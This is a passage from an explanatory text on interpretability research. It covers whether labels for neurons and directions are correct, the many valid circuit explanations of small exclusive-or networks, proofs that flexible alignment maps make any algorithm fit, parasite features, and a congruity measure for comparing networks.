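Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answered that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. The earlier network whose two neurons store its inputs rotated by 20 degrees shows how. Its output depends only on the sum of the two neurons. The direction for the first input is correct by construction, but part of it does not affect this sum. If we remove that part, the swap mixes up the two inputs. With 01 as the base and 10 as the source, the output should be "yes", as it is when both inputs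 are on. But the sum is now 1.28, below the required 1.8, so the output is "no" and the check rejects a correct label.

After the swap, the neurons in the rotated network also have the same values as on an ordinary input, 11, while b in the network with three units becomes −1, a value that no input produces. This is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove an error, since the addition reading of exclusive-or also passed swaps that led to unusual states. Wu and colleagues also argue that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, though they credit the examples with helping the field. Neither argument makes swaps useless, but a high score for a learned direction needs support from other evidence, such as the tests on new prompts that the price-comparison variables passed.

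### Steering

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to change what it writes. If adding a direction labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" makes the model write about the bridge, this looks like strong support for the label. In 2025 the benchmark *AxBench* compared several ways of steering models and detecting concepts in them. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, and the difference between two average activations worked better for detection than the features of sparse autoencoders.

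This result counts against sparse autoencoders as tools, but it is poor evidence about whether their labels are right. A prompt can steer a model well without identifying any unit inside it, and a correctly labelled unit may steer badly because many other units contribute to the same behaviour. By late 2026, single neurons were doing better than *AxBench* might have suggested for untrained units. The neurons that Shone and Dunlap chose matched trained methods at steering. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that developers had trained into models, which is harder to do with wrong labels.

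Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single direction that steers a language model towards four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, depending on how strongly one adds it. If a direction stood for one concept, adding more of it should produce more of that concept, not a different one. In a second experiment, two directions each steered the model towards their own task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task.

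Hewitt used gradient descent to find directions with these properties, so one can object that they are unnatural and that the directions a model really uses may behave normally. He replies that nobody has given a good definition of "natural", that averages of activations are odd too, and that directions found by gradient descent steer better than the alternatives. He also accepts that some directions may truly be linear, so the experiments do not show that labels for directions are usually wrong. They show that steering at one strength is not enough to establish a label, because a direction that produces negative sentiment at one strength may do something else at another.

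### What would be a sufficient test

A sufficient test of the label "Colorado" would start with predictions written before anyone sees the test data. The test passages should come from several collections and cover the neuron's whole range of activation. They should include texts about Utah and Wyoming, and texts about Colorado that never name it. People who do not know the activations would decide which passages fit the label, and researchers would then calculate precision and recall at each level of activation. They would test rival labels, such as "ski resorts" or "the American West", in the same way.

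The researchers would also run their labelling method on random directions and on a copy of the network with random weights. If the resulting labels did as well as the original ones, the test could not distinguish a real finding from an artifact of the method.

The researchers would then change the neuron's activation, using only values that occur in ordinary text. For example, they could take a passage about a ski trip in Colorado and give the neuron the value it has in a similar passage about Utah. The model should then become less likely to name Denver as the state capital, while the passage's language, tense and mood should stay the same. The effect may be small, because many neurons can contribute to one fact, so the researchers should compare it with the effect of equally large changes in random directions. They should also look for cases like Denver, Pennsylvania, where the label implies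 that the neuron's activation is wrong, and check whether correcting it improves the answer.

testingthewaters proposes a further comparison: whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt. Anyone who reads a passage about skiing at Aspen can guess that the model will mention Colorado, with or without a labelled neuron. The label would help more if the prompt gave no hint of Colorado, the neuron was active anyway, and the model went on to place the story in Denver.

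## Whether there is only one correct interpretation

Even careful tests of a label can fail to rule out a rival. The exclusive-or network could be read as doing addition or logic, and swaps favoured addition only if the exact size of some unusual outputs mattered. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data can single out one set of values for its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense, meaning that exactly one explanation meets a given set of criteria for a given network and behaviour.

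### Every explanation of a very small network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute exclusive-or. Each network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. A computer can search a network this small exhaustively, so they could keep looking after they found one explanation that worked. They tested the two main strategies researchers use.

One strategy is to find a circuit, meaning a part of the network that still gives the right answers when the rest is deleted, and then interpret it. A program tested every part that connects the inputs to the output and, in one network, found 85 different circuits. For each circuit, it then looked for ways to treat every neuron as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", by choosing a cutoff above which the neuron's activation counts as 1. An interpretation was valid if each gate's value followed correctly from the gates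 before it. The circuits had about 536 valid interpretations each on average, for a total of 45,543.

The other strategy is to propose an algorithm and then locate it in the network. The researchers took two logical formulas for exclusive-or, matched their intermediate steps to groups of neurons in every possible way, and tested each match with swaps. Both formulas achieved perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, and 159 perfect matches remained after the researchers discarded redundant ones.

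There was therefore no unique interpretation. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour, and each circuit could be interpreted in several ways. More than one algorithm passed the activation-swapping tests, and a single algorithm could pass them when matched to different parts of the network.

Much of the larger number comes from the choice of cutoffs. In our exclusive-or network, h1 takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2. With a cutoff of 0.5 it means "at least one input is on", and with a cutoff of 1.5 it means "both are on". Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of a circuit from another network. As the cutoff rises, the label of one neuron in that circuit changes from "not both" to "neither". A single label that kept all three levels, such as "how many inputs are off", would replace both. Some of the 45,543 readings therefore exist only because every label had to be a yes-or-no statement.

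The algorithms are also more alike than one would expect from the counts. In that second network, four of 56 candidate formulas passed the swaps. One amounts to "at least one input is on, and not both". Another amounts to "it is false that both or neither are on", which is the first with yes and no exchanged. The other two add an unnecessary step. All four depend on whether any input is on and whether both are, so someone who knew that the network draws these two distinctions would already know most of what can be learned from the formulas.

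The counts are too low in other respects. The search covered only logic gates, so it could not have found "carry". When interpreting circuits, it also left out gates spread over several neurons.

### More neurons and more tasks

To test whether the ambiguity was peculiar to tiny networks, Méloux and colleagues varied the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the strategy that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and their neurons, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit.

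Training a network on several logic gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, then levelled off. This supports the idea that a unit's surroundings help determine its label. A language model has vastly more neurons and tasks than these networks, and nobody knows which effect is stronger at that scale.

Changes to the training made less difference. Training to a much lower error slightly reduced how many algorithms fitted, but not how many places each one fitted. Adding noise to the inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the total number of readings from 107,000 to 285,000. Even networks with random weights that happened to compute a logic gate had more than one explanation.

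An exhaustive search is infeasible for a large network but possible for part of one. The researchers trained a network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, with two layers of 128 neurons followed by three layers of three neurons. The three small layers had 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many. This is a single case, and the researchers made the last layers narrow so that they could search them, but the result gives no sign that the problem disappears with more realistic data.

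### How to make any algorithm fit

The result of Sutter and colleagues goes further, because it covers algorithms that have nothing to do with how the network works. It depends on being free to choose any alignment map from activations to variables, and the logic reading of exclusive-or shows how much that choice matters. When we used the neurons themselves as the variables, this reading was right for only 10 of the 16 swaps of "both". Suppose we use these variables instead:

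a = h1 − h2 ("at least one")

b = h2 ("both")

On the four inputs, a is 0, 1, 1 and 1, which matches its label. To swap b, we translate the activations into a and b, replace b, and translate back with h1 = a + b and h2 = b. With 11 as the base and 10 as the source, a stays at 1 and b becomes 0, so h1 = 1, h2 = 0 and the output is 1, as the logic reading predicts. The reading is now right for 15 of the 16 swaps. It fails only with 00 as the base and 11 as the source, where a is 0, b is 1 and the output is −1 instead of 0.

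No input ever produces a = 0 together with b = 1. If the map can be any one-to-one function, we can translate this combination back into any unused activations we like. We choose h1 = 3 and h2 = 1.5 because they give the answer we want, 3 − 3 = 0. The logic reading then passes all 16 swaps, even though the network has not changed.

Sutter and colleagues prove that this trick works in general, given five assumptions. Input-injectivity means that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer. Output-surjectivity means that every layer has, for each possible answer, some set of activations that would make the remaining layers give that answer. The network must also solve the task already, and it must have enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer. Finally, the inputs must be ones that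 can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.

The proof constructs the map layer by layer. It first gives each activation vector new coordinates, each of which is a code number that identifies the whole vector. Because different inputs produce different activation vectors (injectivity), the code number is enough to look up the input and then work out the value of any variable in the algorithm. The coordinate assigned to "carry" therefore determines the correct value for every ordinary input, and a coordinate assigned to anything else would do the same.

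A swap inserts a code number from the source among code numbers from the base. No ordinary input produces such a mixture, so the proof can choose which activations the mixture translates back into. The mixture still records where each part came from, so the algorithm's predicted answer can be worked out from it. By surjectivity, some activations lead to that answer, and the map sends the mixture to them. There are infinitely many suitable choices, so each mixture can have its own. The network then gives the predicted answer after every swap because the map has already worked it out.

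Our exclusive-or network violates the first assumption because the inputs 01 and 10 produce the same activations, but the logical interpretation never requires distinguishing between those inputs.

### Success with untrained networks

A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore used gradient descent to train maps built from reversible neural networks of varying depth. They first tested the task of comparing two pairs of objects. In trained networks, linear maps located the variables for the two equalities in the early layers but did much worse in the third. More powerful maps located them in every layer, so the variables no longer appeared to be confined to the early layers. On networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, the most powerful maps exceeded 80% accuracy. For one algorithm, which stores the identity of the first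 object, accuracy stayed near 50% with every map. The researchers suspect that their maps were too small.

They then tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights. In the task, a text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to". The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Randomly initialised models of every size reached 100% accuracy on swaps of this variable, although none of them could do the task. The theorem does not cover these models, because it assumes that the network gives the right answers.

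The 410-million-weight model began to learn the task only around step 3,000 of its training, but an eight-layer map fitted it almost perfectly at every stage. As training continued, maps with one or two layers also became sufficient, and by the end even a linear map came close. Training therefore measurably reduced the complexity of the map needed to fit the model, which an accuracy of 100% does not show on its own.

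### The rock that runs every program

Philosophers met a similar problem when they asked what makes a physical object a computer. Suppose a program passes through the states A, B and A. A rock warming in the sun also passes through a series of states, and if we call the first and third "A" and the second "B", the rock has gone through the program's states in order. Hilary Putnam and John Searle used arguments of this kind to show that a mere mapping between physical states and program states is too weak a requirement. David Chalmers answered that the object must have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the program and have the same causal relations to one another. The rock fails this requirement because nothing determines what it would have done if the program had been in a different state.

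*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* links this debate to neural networks and offers causal abstraction as a precise version of Chalmers's idea. But causal abstraction is not enough by itself, because the untrained Pythia models pass tests of what would happen under interventions, which the rock does not, without running the algorithm in any useful sense. The puzzle is milder for networks in one respect, since the output can't be redefined and the intervention must actually make the model favour "Juana". The intermediate steps, however, are as open to reinterpretation as the rock's states.

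The same paper accepts that a system implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps. In one awkward example, a circuit for comparing two pairs stores whether the first pair matches and the final answer, but not whether the second pair matches. That third value can be worked out from the other two, so whether the circuit "has" the variable depends on whether we permit a map flexible enough to recover it.

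### Permitting only linear maps

The simplest reply to the theorem is to forbid complicated maps, and Sutter and colleagues report an experiment that supports it. Let p, q and r be three comparisons, each true or false. The formula "(p and q) or (q and r)" always gives the same answer as "q and (p or r)" but has different intermediate steps. They trained one network to store the steps of the first formula and another to store those of the second. With linear maps, the right formula scored almost perfectly in both networks, while the wrong one scored about 75% in the first and 65% in the second. With non-linear maps, both formulas scored close to 100% in both networks.

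The restriction to linear maps works if the network stores its variables linearly, which researchers often do not know. Some small recurrent networks (networks that read a sequence one item at a time) store a symbol as the direction of a vector and its place in the sequence as the vector's size, and a linear map would miss part of this. In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model with a causal variable stored non-linearly. The assumption may therefore be safer for language models, but it could also be that no examples are known because people rarely look for them with non-linear maps.

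Linear maps can also find variables that the model does not use, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show with a made-up rule of grammar: verbs are singular after "man" and plural after "woman". Suppose a model has an activation g, which is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and an activation n, which is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one. It writes "are" if n is above zero and ignores g. It therefore writes "is" after both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter". Now take the coordinates

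s = g

t = n − g

so that n = s + t. The sentence about the man has s = −1 and t = 0, and the one about the woman has s = 1 and t = −2. If we move s from the woman's sentence into the man's, n becomes 1 and the model writes "are". If we move s the other way, n becomes −3 and the model writes "is". The swaps make it look as if gender controls the verb. In fact the coordinate s takes its value from one direction and pushes the activations along another, and the only link between them is in the map.

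The misleading directions that Makelov and colleagues described in 2023 worked in a similar way, but they activated a part of the network that is normally inactive. Here, the model uses direction n all the time for singular and plural, so a check for abnormal activity is less likely to reveal the mistake.

The researchers found such features in real models with maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They rotated the activations and then applied a general linear map to just two coordinates. In Pythia-1b, this was enough for the subject's gender to control the verb. They also tested a more plausible variable, the carry in two-digit addition. Llama-3.1-8B answers "27 + 64" with 91. If we replace the carry with its value from "18 + 11", which has none, the answer should become 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find this variable with rotations, but with the new maps, the researchers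 found a coordinate that controlled the tens digit as predicted.

This coordinate had little to do with how the model adds. Deleting the two-dimensional space that contained it lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random spaces of the same size had no measurable effect. Other parts of the model could have compensated for the deletion, so the researchers also examined the geometry. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, which the model does compute, the corresponding directions could line up.

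*Parasite Features* includes a proof that even pure rotations can find such features, under stricter assumptions. The rotations behind the price-comparison results for Alpaca could therefore have the same problem, though the maps that succeeded here were more flexible. With linear maps, a researcher can be right that a direction carries information about gender and still be wrong about what determines the verb. The researcher then knows more about what the network represents, but still doesn't know what causes its output.

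### Demanding more of the explanation

Méloux and colleagues suggest applying causal abstraction more strictly, so that an explanation must account for every state of the network and researchers must justify on causal grounds any part they leave out. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under interventions does not show where in the network each variable is represented. Locating the variables requires a separate correspondence between them and blocks of the network.

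Deleting the supposed carry was a test of this kind, and it exposed an error. But we cannot use stricter requirements like this to choose between interpretations that involve the same parts of the network. "At least one" and "both", for example, are labels for the same two neurons as "count" and "carry". Ruling out every irrelevant part can therefore partly solve the causal problem, by showing exactly where the causes are, without settling what those parts mean.

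### New inputs and simpler maps

The map in the theorem is a huge lookup table, so one reply is to require that it also work on inputs that were not used to build it. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 410-million-weight model, using one set of names to train the map and a different set to test it. On the untrained model, even complex maps now failed. On the trained model, a complex map was still perfect and a linear one did reasonably well. The added requirement therefore rules out the most embarrassing result, in which a model that had learned nothing passed the test.

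Test results depend heavily on how new the inputs are. The original test sentences were also absent from the map's training data, but they reused the same names, and that was enough for the untrained model to score 100%. Success on new inputs is good evidence that the network has learned something relevant, but it does not establish which algorithm or variables the network uses. In the task with three comparisons, both formulas passed on freshly generated inputs when the maps were non-linear. The false carry also controlled the answers to sums that the researchers had held back.

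Another reply is to count a map's complexity against the explanation. A researcher could report the simplest map that reaches a given accuracy, and compare it with the simplest map that reaches the same accuracy on an untrained copy of the model. This would distinguish the trained Pythia model from its random starting point. But there is no agreed way to weigh accuracy against complexity. If a linear map reaches 95% and a two-layer map reaches 100%, it is unclear which is better evidence. The same dispute arose over probes, and researchers never settled it. Complex maps also have a practical drawback, because someone who needs an eight-layer neural network to read a variable out of a model is relying on another black box.

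One could prefer simple explanations as well as simple maps, for example by always choosing the smallest circuit. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough. In their experiments, selecting for sparsity still left more than one explanation, and they ask why one extra node should rule out an entirely different explanation.

### Accepting more than one explanation

Some researchers would rather drop the requirement that a network have only one correct explanation. On this pragmatic view, several explanations are acceptable if each lets us predict and control the network's behaviour. Classical mechanics similarly has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe a system in different terms and make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues take the pragmatic view seriously and recommend that researchers state what they want an explanation for.

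The false carry shows why that matters, because it works well for changing the tens digit of an answer but is wrong as an explanation of how Llama adds. Similarly, the two readings of exclusive-or predict equally well when the staircase lamp is on, but they are not interchangeable for someone who wants to reuse h1 elsewhere. An engineer who takes h1 to be a yes-or-no signal for "at least one" will not expect it to output a 2.

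The pragmatic reply is convincing when competing explanations agree in every situation anyone cares about. It is weaker when they have been compared only on familiar inputs, because they may differ on unfamiliar ones. Where the reply succeeds, the network is no longer a black box for prediction and control. There is still no single answer to what a unit stands for, though a pragmatist would say that none is needed.

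### Comparing networks without explaining them

Sun and Toneva try to determine whether two networks work in the same way without choosing an explanation of how they work. They consider two interpretations equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

To apply it, they create variants of each model by altering parts that do not matter for the task. They then check whether the first model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the second model, and repeat the comparison with the roles reversed. If the two models work in the same way, the variant should win only about half the time. The score, called congruity, is

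congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

where n is the number of rounds, each with two comparisons, and s is how often the model's own variant was more similar. In ten rounds there are 20 comparisons. If the variant wins 11 of them, the score is 0.9, and if it wins all 20, the score is 0.

The researchers tested the method on transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They hand-wrote six algorithms for the task, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. All the models gave nearly the same answers, so the method had detected a difference in how they worked.

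On the task with two names, earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit and Pythia models another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two pairs from different families scored unexpectedly high. Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion weights appeared equivalent, which suggests that researchers could study the small one and apply what they learn to the large one.

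The method itself depends on interpretation. To create variants of the GPT-2 and Pythia models, Sun and Toneva altered components outside the circuits that earlier studies had identified, but Méloux and colleagues found that a network can have many valid circuits. The method also compares activations by linear similarity, so it could miss a similarity that only a non-linear map would reveal. Even a perfect score would show only that an explanation of one model should also work for the other, and both would remain semantically and causally opaque. Someone who looked for that explanation in the smaller Pythia model would still have to choose among its circuits and among the interpretations of each.
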